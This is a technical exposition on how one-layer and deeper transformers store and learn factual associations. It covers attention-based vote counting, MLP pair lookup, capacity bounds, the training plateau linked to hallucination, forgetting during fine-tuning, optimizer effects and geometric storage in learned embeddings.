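Let $A_r$ be the set of all answers that relation $r$ has for any subject. A key assumption is that the answer sets of different relations do not overlap. Capitals and presidents meet this condition, since no president is a city. Several subjects may share an answer within one relation. $D$ is the size of the largest answer set.

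The model has one attention layer with $H$ heads, with or without an MLP after it. Each token $z$ has one random unit vector $\varphi(z)$, used as both its input and output embedding. The right answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, including the noise tokens. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) later used the same task to compare training methods.

### Attention as a filter

Both constructions use attention to pick out the subject and the relation. Each head handles a group $G_h$, which contains either subjects or relations. Because the last token is always EOS, a head's query never changes, and the head needs only one score for each token. The construction sets

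$$W_K^\top W_Q = \beta \sum_{z \in G_h} \varphi(z)\,\varphi(\text{EOS})^\top + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\varphi(\text{EOS})\,\varphi(\text{EOS})^\top .$$

This is another sum of outer products. It gives a score of about $\beta$ to the tokens in the group, $\beta/2$ to EOS and 0 to everything else. If the prompt contains a token from the group, the head attends to that token. Otherwise it attends to EOS and adds nothing, because its value matrix maps EOS to zero.

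The proof lets $\beta$ go to infinity, but moderate values work well. Suppose a prompt has 32 tokens, and a head gives exact scores of 20 to its token, 10 to EOS and 0 to every other token. The head then puts 99.995% of its attention on its token when that token is present, and 99.86% on EOS when it is absent.

One head can cover only a limited number of tokens, because the random vectors in its group overlap with those outside it. Each group must have somewhat fewer than $d$ tokens, so a large set of subjects needs several groups. Each prompt activates exactly one subject group and one relation group.

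### Counting votes

In the attention-only construction, the value and output matrices store a list of answers for each token. A subject's list $A_s$ contains its answers for all relations, and a relation's list is $A_r$. If a head has full dimension, its matrices are

$$W_O W_V \approx \sum_{z \in G_h} \Big(\sum_{a \in A_z} \varphi(a)\Big)\,\varphi(z)^\top .$$

Smaller heads use a random projection of the same matrix. The head that finds "France" outputs the sum of the vectors for "Paris", "French", "euro" and France's other answers. The head that finds "capital" outputs the sum of the vectors for all capitals. The layer adds the two outputs, and each token's final score is approximately the number of lists that contain it:

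| Candidate | Votes from "France" | Votes from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these matrices, one list links France to Paris without specifying the relation, and another marks Paris as the capital of some country. The model recovers the fact that Paris is the capital of France from the overlap between the two lists, even though no single term combines France, capital and Paris.

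The overlap contains only one answer because no two relations share an answer. Any token on France's list is France's answer for some relation $r'$. If the token is also a capital, then $r'$ must be "capital".

The votes are approximate because random vectors are not exactly orthogonal. In the proof, each vote differs from its ideal value of 0 or 1 by at most 0.2, so the right answer scores at least 1.6 and any other token scores at most 1.4.

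Pretrained models show a rougher version of this pattern. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found some heads that attend mostly to the subject and others that attend mostly to the relation. Each kind also raises the scores of wrong attributes, and the sum of the contributions is more reliable than any one of them.

### Birth city and work city

Vote counting fails when two relations share answers. Anya was born in Princeton and works in Menlo Park, so both cities are on her list. If someone else in the data was born in Menlo Park, both cities are also on the list for "birth city". A query for Anya's birth city then gives Princeton and Menlo Park two votes each. The query for her work city can end in the same tie, and small errors in the votes decide both answers.

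Unequal votes do not solve the problem in general. Suppose Ben was born in Menlo Park and works in Princeton. Let $f_A$ be the amount by which Anya's token favours Princeton over Menlo Park, with $f_B$ for Ben's token and $g_{\text{birth}}$ and $g_{\text{work}}$ for the relations. Correct answers to all four queries require

$$f_A + g_{\text{birth}} > 0, \quad f_B + g_{\text{work}} > 0, \quad f_A + g_{\text{work}} < 0, \quad f_B + g_{\text{birth}} < 0 .$$

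The first two inequalities make the sum of all four numbers positive and the last two make it negative, so no fixed votes can meet all four conditions.

Attention can avoid this limit by using separate heads for separate relations. For example, a head could store only birth cities if it attended to the subject only when the relation is "birth city". It could do this if every other relation token received a higher attention score than the subject in that head. The capacity theorem for vote counting does not cover this arrangement. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that $R$ heads without an MLP can handle shared answers if the embeddings are also free to encode the facts.

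### Looking up the pair in an MLP

The second construction uses attention only to collect the subject and relation tokens. The subject heads write a projection $\tilde\varphi(s)$ of the subject's vector into one half of the embedding space, and the relation heads write $\tilde\varphi(r)$ into the other half. The MLP must then map $\tilde\varphi(s) + \tilde\varphi(r)$ to the answer's vector.

A linear map could not do this job, because it would transform the two parts separately and add the results, which is vote counting again. The MLP's nonlinearity lets it respond to the combination. With suitably chosen weights and enough neurons, its output is approximately proportional to

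$$\sum_{s',\,r'} \varphi\big(a^*(s',r')\big)\;\big(\tilde\varphi(s')^\top \tilde\varphi(s)\big)^p\;\big(\tilde\varphi(r')^\top \tilde\varphi(r)\big)^k ,$$

where the sum runs over all stored facts and $p$ and $k$ are odd powers. Each stored answer has a weight that is a product of two factors, so the weight is large only if both the subject and the relation match. At $d = 1000$, a matching dot product is about 0.5 and a mismatched one is typically about 0.02. With $p = k = 3$, a fact about France with the wrong relation gets less than a ten-thousandth of the right fact's weight.

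Anya's birth city and work city now have different keys, so they no longer tie. The lookup does not need separate answer sets.

Vote counting has its own advantage when a known fact is queried in new wording. Suppose the training data covers every country's language with the token "language", and every country's except France's with a second token, "tongue", so the prompt "France, tongue" is new. "French" gets one vote from France's list and another from the list for "tongue", because Monaco's answer is also French. No other language is on both lists, so vote counting gives the right answer. The pair lookup has never stored the key (France, tongue), so its output is only interference.

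This advantage depends on at least one other country in the "tongue" data having French as its answer. Otherwise, "French" would be missing from the second list. Vote counting would also not transfer capitals to a new wording, since Paris is the capital of only one country. These are consequences of the two constructions, which Nichani and colleagues did not test on unseen pairs.

### What each size condition pays for

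The two capacity theorems give conditions under which, with high probability over the random embeddings, there exist weights that answer every prompt correctly. The symbol $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least this order, up to logarithmic factors", and $C(a)$ is the number of facts with answer $a$.

| Quantity | Attention only | Attention plus MLP | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension | $d \ge \tilde\Omega(\max(R, D))$ | $d \ge \tilde\Omega(1)$ | Keeps the answers in a list distinguishable |
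| Total head dimension | $Hd_h \ge \tilde\Omega(S+R)$ | $Hd_h \ge \tilde\Omega(S+R)$ | Finds and transmits the subject and relation |
| MLP width | – | $m \ge \tilde\Omega(\max_a C(a))$ | Limits interference between facts with the same answer |
| MLP size | – | $md \ge \tilde\Omega(SR)$ | Stores all subject-relation pairs |

The first condition is strict for vote counting because a list is a sum of vectors. With 200 capitals at $d = 1000$, the overlaps among their vectors typically change each capital's vote by about 0.45. This error alone would make about 11 of the other 199 capitals outscore Paris on average. Better weights could even out the votes, but the plain sum needs $d$ to be many times larger than the number of items in the list.

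Attention has $4Hdd_h$ parameters. In the attention-only case, this count is of order $SR$, the number of facts, if there are at least as many subjects as relations and $R \ge D$. It can be much larger than $SR$ if there are few relations with many answers each. For 10,000 people, 10 relations and 5,000 answers per relation, the conditions require about 200 million attention parameters to store 100,000 facts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

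With an MLP, $d$ can be far smaller than the size of the answer lists. At $d = 1000$, the same 100,000 facts need only about 200,000 MLP parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. But attention still needs 40 million parameters, almost all of them for the 10,000 people. It needs this many because random embeddings give the subjects no common feature that separates them from noise, so the key-query matrices have to store every subject individually. If learned embeddings marked all subjects with a shared component, a single head could find any of them.

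The width condition matters for relations with few answers. If a relation divides 10,000 people between two answers, at least 5,000 facts share one of the answers, so $m$ has to be of that order.

*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) proves that one attention layer can memorize $Hd_h + d$ associations between whole sequences and next tokens. Under the vote-counting theorem, the number of facts can be closer to $Hd_h \cdot d$. Both results are lower bounds on capacity, and the factual task is more structured because one subject vector can retrieve $R$ answers at once.

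Nichani and colleagues also extend their counting bound to this task. For a large enough vocabulary and enough subjects, a model without errors needs at least

$$B \ge SR \log D + (1-c)\,RD \log\frac{|V|}{D}$$

bits, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term covers the choice among $D$ answers for each fact. The second covers which tokens belong to each relation's answer set.

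As with the single MLP memory, the capacity theorems are of little use for small networks because their logarithmic factors are too large, so evidence about such networks has to come from training them. The formal attention-only theorem multiplies $\max(R,D)$ by the sixth power of $\log(|V|SR/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For 32 subjects, 32 relations, $D = 8$, 64 noise tokens and $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithmic factor is about 29 million.

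### Trained models of different shapes

Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with very different divisions between attention and MLP. The total head dimension $Hd_h$ and the MLP width each ranged from $d/4$ to $4d$. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts on which it reached at least 99% accuracy, and they counted all $SR$ facts in that set as stored. In the main experiment, they increased $S$ and $R$ together and fixed $D = 8$, so a model that used only the relation would be right 12.5% of the time.

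Across models with roughly a thousand to a million total parameters, the number of stored facts grew linearly with parameter count. The trend also held with 4 or 16 heads, with far more subjects than relations, and with answer sets as large as the set of subjects.

A second experiment used a fixed set of 1,024 facts ($S = R = 32$, $D = 8$) and varied the sizes of the attention layer and the MLP separately. Models with fewer attention parameters could still reach nearly full accuracy if they had a larger MLP, and vice versa. A larger MLP no longer compensated when attention became too small, which is consistent with the condition on $Hd_h$.

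The theorems require either attention or the MLP to be large enough on its own. In the experiments, their combined size mattered instead, which suggests that trained models can divide the facts between the two. This evidence is indirect because the measurements did not identify which computation produced each answer.

Each run used about 16.8 million training prompts, so with 1,024 facts, each fact appeared about 16,000 times, each time with new noise. The results therefore show how much a network can store after heavy repetition, and they don't estimate how much it can store when each fact appears only a few times.

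*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* tests more directly whether a transformer can use an MLP as its store. It places ready-made fact-storing MLPs inside transformers and measures whether the answers depend on the MLP or on facts memorized in attention. Four changes were sufficient to make the transformers use the MLP:

- the transformer and the MLP shared their embeddings;
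- the transformer had no residual connections;
- the normalization before the MLP stayed frozen;
- the value and output matrices of attention stayed fixed at the identity.

With the last change, attention passes on token vectors unchanged, much as in the pair-lookup construction. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement works when researchers impose it, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

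With finite $\beta$, attention also leaves some weight on other tokens, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong key. *MLPs are Hebbians* therefore requires the right answer to outscore the others by a margin bounded away from zero, because a small error in the key could erase a tiny margin.

### The distance to a language model

Nichani and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but this is not evidence that a large model has them. They leave open whether larger models use similar constructions, and whether probing could determine if a particular fact is stored in the attention matrices or in the MLP.

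Their task is simpler than real text in that every subject is a single token and every query has exactly one right answer. A full name such as "Anya Briar Forger" takes at least three tokens. A filter that picks out tokens one by one would select "Forger" and retrieve the answers for everyone with that surname, so a real model has to combine the parts of the name first. A model with several layers can do this before it looks up the fact, but a one-layer theorem does not describe this step.

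The random embeddings are a further simplification. Gupta et al. (2025), in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, found that the subject representations real models use for factual recall are significantly less orthogonal than the associative-memory picture suggests. Capacity estimates based on random vectors may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same matrices can store in a language model.

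Finally, the training and test prompts have the same form. Every training example consists of a subject and a relation, followed by the answer the model must predict, so 99% accuracy shows that the model stores the facts in the format used in training. The task has no separate factual statements that a model would have to learn from before answering questions.

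## How training stores facts, and in what order

The capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Nichani and colleagues studied gradient descent on a simplified version of their subject-relation task. The model first learns which answers fit the relation, and only later which of them belongs to the subject. In between, it answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

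### A random capital for France

The simplified model has one attention head and no MLP. Its attention is linear, which means that it leaves out the softmax, and its embeddings are orthogonal, so stored pairs do not interfere. Two kinds of trainable numbers determine its output. One is the attention $b(z)$ that the end marker pays to token $z$, and the other is the vote $v(z,a)$ of token $z$ for answer $a$. The score of an answer is

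$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} b(z_i)\, v(z_i, a).$$

This is vote counting with adjustable votes.

Nichani and colleagues train the model by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is an average over all possible prompts, so there is no sampling error. They prove that the loss converges to zero from a small, uniform starting point. They also prove that when subjects far outnumber relations, the model passes through a stage where its predictions nearly match the distribution of answers given the relation alone. At that point, all the weights for subject and noise tokens are still close to zero. They call this stage hallucination because the model gives a plausible answer that is usually wrong.

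They illustrate the result with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. The loss starts at $\log 32 = 3.47$, since the model spreads its probability evenly over all 32 answers. It then stays near $\log 8 = 2.08$ once the model has narrowed the choice to the 8 answers for the right relation, and finally falls to zero. The second theorem requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, or 128 subjects here, so the plateau also occurs with far fewer subjects than the theorem requires. A head with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar plateau.

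### Why the relation comes first

A given relation appears in every fourth prompt of this run, and a given subject only in every sixteenth. Frequency is most of the explanation, but the number of answers that each token has to support also matters. Let $g(z,a)$ be the share of prompts that contain $z$ and have answer $a$, minus the share the model currently predicts. Gradient flow then changes the two kinds of weights as follows:

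$$\frac{d}{dt}\,v(z,a) = b(z)\,g(z,a), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,b(z) = \sum_a v(z,a)\,g(z,a).$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both start slowly and then grow exponentially, at the rate $\lambda_z = \sqrt{\sum_a g(z,a)^2}$. If all facts are equally frequent and each answer of a relation belongs to equally many subjects, the rates at the start are

$$\lambda_{\text{relation}} = \frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{RD}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{D-1}{RD}}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_{\text{relation}}}{\lambda_{\text{subject}}} = \frac{S}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{D-1}}.$$

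For 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers, the ratio is about 2.6. This is enough to separate the two stages because the growth is exponential. Nichani and colleagues started all weights at 0.00001. When the attention to relations reaches 1, the attention to subjects is still below 0.001.

The subject weights grow while the relation weights are still being learned. As long as the predictions ignore the subject, $g$ for a subject token stays exactly the same, whether the model is guessing among 32 answers or among 8, so the subject weights grow at a constant rate throughout the plateau. This growth barely affects the loss, because a subject affects the score only through the product of two tiny numbers.

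The order depends on the dataset. With many relations and few subjects, the ratio can fall below 1, in which case the model learns the subject's associations first. Such a model would associate "Paris", "French" and "euro" with France before it could distinguish which of them is the capital.

### The same plateau in models trained on biographies

Gradient flow on a one-layer model is very different from ordinary training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for the same pattern in an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, trained in a standard way on invented biographies. By default, the data covered 64,000 people with six attributes each, and the model saw about two million biographies, or 32 per person.

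The biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues avoid the shortcut that interfered with recall of Anya Briar Forger's employer. Every sentence repeats the full name, the order of the sentences changes each time, and each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, 20 of the templates appear in training and the other 5 are used only for testing. A low loss on the test sentences therefore shows that the model can produce the fact in a new wording. Zucchet and colleagues also treat their measure as a stand-in for the ability to answer questions, although it does not show that the model can do so.

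They compare the loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible for a model that knows how each attribute is distributed but nothing about individuals. For the employer, with 500 companies to choose from, this is $\log 500 = 6.2$. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned the distribution of each attribute and reached the baseline.
2. The loss stayed at the baseline, and accuracy stayed near zero.
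3. The model gradually learned which attributes belong to which person.

The second phase is the same as the relation-only stage. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a recurrent network without attention.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But gradient flow predicts the same dependence without any sampling, because $\lambda_{\text{subject}}$ is proportional to $1/S$, so the plateau's length alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

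### What attention learns during the plateau

The loss barely moves during the plateau, but the attention patterns change. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies at various steps, then trained a second model from scratch while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies. The later in the plateau the copy came from, the faster the second model learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

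Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception: they were worse than those of an untrained model. At this point the reference model had just learned the distribution of each attribute, and it attended mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, such as "works for", and less to the name. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the path of the error signal. When the model mispredicts a person's employer, the correction reaches the person's name only through attention. If attention is spread over other words, the correction mostly reaches those words, and the MLPs that should store the fact learn little. In the equations of the one-layer model, the same bottleneck is the factor $b(z)$ in the growth of the votes, so a subject's votes can hardly change while the subject receives almost no attention.

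The transplant is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck, because it changes only the attention patterns. The account of which words matter has weaker support because it relies on average attention weights, which do not show what information a head transfers from the words it attends to.

### Famous and obscure people

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by drawing the $i$-th person with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so that everyone is equally likely to be drawn when $\alpha = 0$. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The model apparently learns where to look for a name from the most frequent people, and can then use the same attention pattern for everyone else.

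Uneven exposure gives the model fewer biographies of the rare people. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and 64,000 people, the most frequent person would appear in about 50,000 of the two million biographies and the rarest in about 7, compared with 32 for everyone under equal exposure. So although uneven exposure shortens the plateau, it slows the phase after it. The best distribution was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the training. Very uneven exposure was harmful, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

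Changing the distribution during training avoids much of this conflict. In an experiment with 128,000 people, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of them and then on all of them equally, and it reached 94.9% accuracy. As a check, they trained a model on only 83,000 of these people for the whole run. Its accuracy was 97.7% on those people, equivalent to only 63% across all 128,000.

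Their result partly explains an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model recalls facts about other people better when its training data includes some "celebrities" with many biographies each.

### What new people do to old facts

When the model was fine-tuned on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Some old facts survived even when the average loss had returned to roughly the no-knowledge baseline.

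The attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, so the damage must be elsewhere. To test whether the MLPs could be responsible, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small MLP, without attention, to map 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. When they trained it on new pairs, its performance on the old ones fell in much the same way.

A plain outer-product memory, which gives every stored pair equal weight, has too little additional interference to explain this. Going from 64,000 to 68,000 pairs raises the standard deviation of the interference by only 3%. In fine-tuning, however, the trained model starts with confident but mostly wrong predictions about people it has never seen. Under the cross-entropy loss, these confident errors produce large corrections to weights that the old facts also use.

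Additional training on rare people already in the data caused no such collapse. In one run, a model had about 50% accuracy on the 120,000 less frequent people in its training set. Fine-tuning on them raised its accuracy to almost 70%.

### Few examples and overlapping embeddings

Gradient flow assumes unlimited data, and the proof by Nichani and colleagues also assumes orthogonal embeddings. Vural and colleagues drop both assumptions, but they study a simpler task and a very short training run. Their model must find the one specially marked token among $L$ random tokens and return its partner. The task has no relation, so the analysis cannot show whether training goes through a relation-only stage. Training consists of three gradient steps, first on the value matrix, then on attention, then on the value matrix again.

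Let $V$ be the number of tokens, and so also of facts, $n$ the number of training examples and $m$ the width of the MLP. Up to logarithmic factors, the model learns the task if

$$\frac{1}{VL^2} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{n\sqrt{L}\,d\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{n\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{nd\sqrt{m}} .$$

The left side measures how strongly the attention step picks up the mark. The three terms on the right are errors that could mask it, and all of them shrink as $n$ or $d$ grows. Training also needs at least about $V \log V$ examples for every token to appear once, and $md$ must be at least of order $V$ for the model to store the facts.

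Which error matters most depends on the shape of the network, and the phase diagram of Vural and colleagues divides the possibilities into three regions. For sequences longer than $d$, the rule gives these requirements:

| Largest error | Source | Region | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP noise | Random input weights of the MLP | $m < d^2L$ and $m < dV$ | $VL^2/(d\sqrt m)$ |
| Gradient noise | Chance variation among the examples | $m > d^2L$ and $V > dL$ | $VL^{3/2}/d^2$ |
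| Mean bias | Nonzero average of the token vectors | $m > dV$ and $V < dL$ | $\sqrt V L^2/d^{3/2}$ |

Without an MLP, the mean bias is always the bottleneck, and the condition becomes

$$d^2 \;\gtrsim\; \max\!\left(V,\; \frac{V^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}}\right).$$

When there are about as many examples as tokens, the first term dominates as long as $L$ stays below roughly $V^{5/8}$. For 10,000 tokens, this limit is a sequence length of about 300, ignoring constants and logarithms. The model has to trade storage against data only for longer sequences.

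Experiments with the three-step procedure support these exponents. When $L$ grew in proportion to $V$ and $n$ in proportion to $V \log V$, the number of parameters needed grew as $V^{2.02}$, close to the predicted $V^2$. With $n$ proportional to $V^{1.5}$, the measured exponent was 1.42 and the predicted one about 1.33. However, Vural and colleagues fitted these lines where the models reached only 10 to 15% accuracy, while the theorem is about accuracy close to 100%. After 16 passes through the data with Adam, a common optimizer, capacity was close to the optimal rate, and both $n$ and $L$ still had an effect. The exact rule therefore applies only to the start of training.

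In both the proof and the transplant experiment, nearly all the difficulty is in getting attention to find the informative token. Storing the associations after that is comparatively easy.

### Muon and the slow subject

The relation-only stage also depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent takes large steps in directions where the gradient is large. Muon, an optimizer that some developers use for large language models, decomposes each update matrix into independent directions and gives them equal strength by setting the singular values to 1.

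*Muon Learns Facts Better* (October 2026) compares the two on the task of Nichani and colleagues, again with linear attention and orthogonal embeddings, but with a different answer for every subject-relation pair. From a symmetric start, the probability of the right answer splits into a subject factor and a relation factor:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(S-1)\,e^{-x_S}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+(R-1)\,e^{-x_R}} .$$

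Here $x_S$ and $x_R$ are the amounts that the right subject and the right relation add to an answer's score. Under gradient flow, the two amounts grow independently, and the subject factor takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long as the relation factor to reach a given accuracy. The growth rates derived above give the same ratio, since $D = S$ when all answers differ. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subject factor takes about twice as long. Under an idealized version of Muon, the ratio is close to 1, and the relation-only stage nearly disappears.

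Muon also shortens the end of training, when accuracy is high and gradients are very small. At this stage, the time that gradient flow takes to reach a given error is almost inversely proportional to that error, while Muon's time grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse error.

The analysis models Adam as an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the result depends on the coordinates in which the embeddings are written. Some choices of orthogonal embeddings produce a long relation-only stage, others produce none, and in some cases the model learns the subject first.

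One experiment trained a small language model on questions and answers about 8,192 invented people with six attributes each. With plain stochastic gradient descent, errors about the person hardly fell before step 10,000. They fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. All three had similar accuracy after step 30,000, so in this experiment Muon sped up learning but did not lead the model to learn more facts.

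The advantage may last longer for rare facts, since a model may never see them often enough to catch up. *Muon Learns Facts Better* cites a 2025 analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which Muon learned the rare classes of a linear associative memory more effectively than competing optimizers. It also cites Dragutinović and colleagues (2026), who warn that more balanced learning can do harm. In their experiments, the order in which gradient descent learns sometimes helped a model find representations that several tasks could share, and Muon could remove this benefit.

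### Does the plateau explain hallucination?

A language model that has not learned where someone was born often still names a real city. The relation-only stage could explain this. The relation is easier to fit than the subject, so a partly trained model gets the type of answer right before it gets the answer right.

The growth rate of a subject's weights is proportional to how often the subject appears. In the one-layer model, a subject that is a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long to affect the answer. Even a deployed model, which has trained far longer than the models in these experiments, could therefore have left the plateau long ago for France and still be on it for an obscure village.

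The main objection is that a model on the plateau is well calibrated. If it has 800 cities to choose from and knows nothing about the person, it gives each city a probability of about 1/800. A program that samples from these probabilities will almost always print a wrong city, but you can tell from the probabilities that the model is guessing.

In contrast, Zucchet and colleagues found that overconfident errors appeared in their trained models together with knowledge, at the end of the relation-only stage. They tested the models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data, for whom the no-knowledge baseline is the best possible result. The models matched this baseline during the plateau. Soon after the plateau, when the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, their loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline because they gave high probabilities to wrong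 answers.

The theory with orthogonal embeddings cannot explain this effect, because an unseen subject has almost no weights of its own, so the relation determines the prediction. Overlapping embeddings can explain it, because an unseen name partly matches the keys of many stored names. The answers stored for those names add up to a random pattern of scores in which one answer may stand out. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in the same number of neurons would make this worse, but they did not test it.

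Attention patterns transfer between subjects, which is also evidence against a separate plateau for every rare subject. Once a model has learned to attend to the names of people who appear often in the training data, it also attends to rare names, and it then retrieves whatever they partly match.

The relation-only stage therefore explains why wrong answers have the right type better than it explains why models are confident in them. It also does not explain errors with other causes, such as question-answer training with too few examples of a relation. For rare subjects, a model on the plateau should spread its probability over many answers, whereas interference should concentrate it on a few. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models were less confident about unseen people than about those they had trained on, so confidence can help detect such errors, but not reliably.

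## Facts stored in learned embeddings instead of weight matrices

The capacity theorems assume fixed random embeddings, so the weight matrices must store all the facts. In the rival account, called geometric storage, training encodes the facts in the embeddings, and the rest of the network only has to select the right answer from them.

### Paths that no training example spells out

The first evidence comes from memorized graphs. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a star-shaped graph, in which thousands of separate arms leave a central node. Each arm is a chain of nodes ending in a leaf, and each node is one token. Some training examples give one edge, written as a node followed by its neighbour, and together they cover every edge in both directions. Others give a leaf followed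 by the path to it from the centre, but only for some of the arms. They tested the models on the leaves of the remaining arms.

The first step away from the centre is the hard one, because every later node has only one onward neighbour. The right first node depends on the leaf at the far end of the arm, and no training example contains both the first node and the leaf of a test arm. In graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models chose the right first node for up to 100% of the test leaves, even when the path examples trained them to predict only that node. A random guess among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also succeeded.

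This is hard to explain if the model uses a lookup table of unstructured vectors. The table's matrix gives a high score only to pairs of neighbours, so the network would have to start at the leaf and look up one predecessor after another until it reached the start of the arm. Training never rewards a correct intermediate lookup, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a random guess, so the gradient gives almost no guidance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning such a chain should take time exponential in its length. They present this as an intuition, since most hardness theorems concern the worst function in a class, not a particular one. Their more direct evidence is that models with frozen embeddings failed.

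With trainable embeddings, the leaf and the first node of an arm ended up with more similar vectors than nodes on different arms. The model can therefore find the first node in one step, however long the arm is, by comparing the leaf with the centre's neighbours and choosing the best match.

A cycle of 15 nodes, which they also tested, shows how single edges can produce vectors that reflect longer distances. Place the nodes on a circle, 24 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is then 0.91. It is 0.67 for nodes two steps apart and −0.98 for nodes seven steps apart, although no training example mentions a pair more than one step apart. (Each node's dot product with itself is 1, so a real network also has to stop a node from predicting itself.)

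The circle comes from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours. The entries of $A^\ell$ give the number of walks of length $\ell$ between two nodes, and the largest eigenvalues of $A$ dominate more as $\ell$ grows. For the 15-node cycle, the two eigenvectors that form the circle have eigenvalue 1.83, and the next pair has eigenvalue 1.34. The ratio between these eigenvalues is about 1.4 in $A$ and about 6.5 in $A^6$. An embedding that keeps mainly the top eigenvectors therefore reflects connections over many steps. In a two-layer network without attention, gradient descent found essentially this two-dimensional circle, although the embeddings had 100 dimensions.

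### Either kind of storage fits the edges

The networks could also have memorized the edges as a lookup table, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not explain why they usually didn't. They rule out four explanations:

- Path examples are unnecessary, because the geometry also appeared in models that trained only on edges.
- Lack of capacity is not the reason, because the small networks could fit the same edges with frozen embeddings and one trainable matrix.
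- The geometry is not easier to find. In wide networks, a lookup table formed within two steps of gradient descent, and the geometry took a hundred or more.
- It is not much more compact either. For sparse graphs such as the star and the cycle, a lookup table needs at most about twice as many bits.

The outcome also depends on the initial scale of the embeddings, the learning rate and weight decay. On the cycle, a network whose embeddings started with a standard deviation of 0.02 learned a geometry. With a standard deviation of 1 and the same low learning rate, the embeddings stayed nearly orthogonal and the network stored the edges associatively. At this larger standard deviation, the network did learn a geometry when trained with a higher learning rate or strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

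None of this shows that a language model stores capitals geometrically. Country-capital pairs are separate edges that don't join into longer paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for such disjoint facts and find the geometric view necessary only where facts depend on each other.

### Anya's vector contains her answers

Ravfogel and colleagues (May 2026) extend the idea to facts with no pattern to exploit. They use $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation is a random one-to-one mapping from subjects to a shared set of $N$ answers. Each subject's embedding contains a code for each of its answers, and nothing brings related subjects close together.

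Take three facts about Anya Briar Forger, and treat her name as a single token for now. She was born in Princeton, works in Menlo Park and is employed by Meta Platforms. Give each answer a short code of plus and minus ones:

- Princeton: $(1, 1, -1, -1)$
- Menlo Park: $(1, -1, 1, -1)$
- Meta Platforms: $(1, -1, -1, 1)$

Anya's embedding stacks the three codes in a fixed order, with birth city first, work city second and employer third, and ends with a zero. A relation's embedding is zero except in that last coordinate, which holds the relation's number. For "Anya, work city", attention adds the two vectors, so the MLP receives all three codes and the number 2.

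The MLP now has to erase two of the blocks. Write $v_\ell$ for the code in block $\ell$, $j$ for the number of the relation and $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0. The MLP computes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \Big( \big[v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big]_+ \Big),$$

and subtracts the penalty $2|\ell - j|$ from each coordinate separately. A penalty of zero leaves a block unchanged. Any other penalty is at least 2, which makes both brackets zero because no coordinate is larger than 1 in size.

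| Block | Code | Penalty for "work city" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, birth city | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2, work city | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3, employer | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The sum of the outputs is the code for Menlo Park. It scores 4 against its own code and 0 against the other two.

No neuron in this MLP stores anything about Anya. Ben was born in Menlo Park and works in Princeton, so his two city codes are in the opposite blocks from hers. The same MLP answers correctly for him too, whereas fixed votes could not give correct answers for both people.

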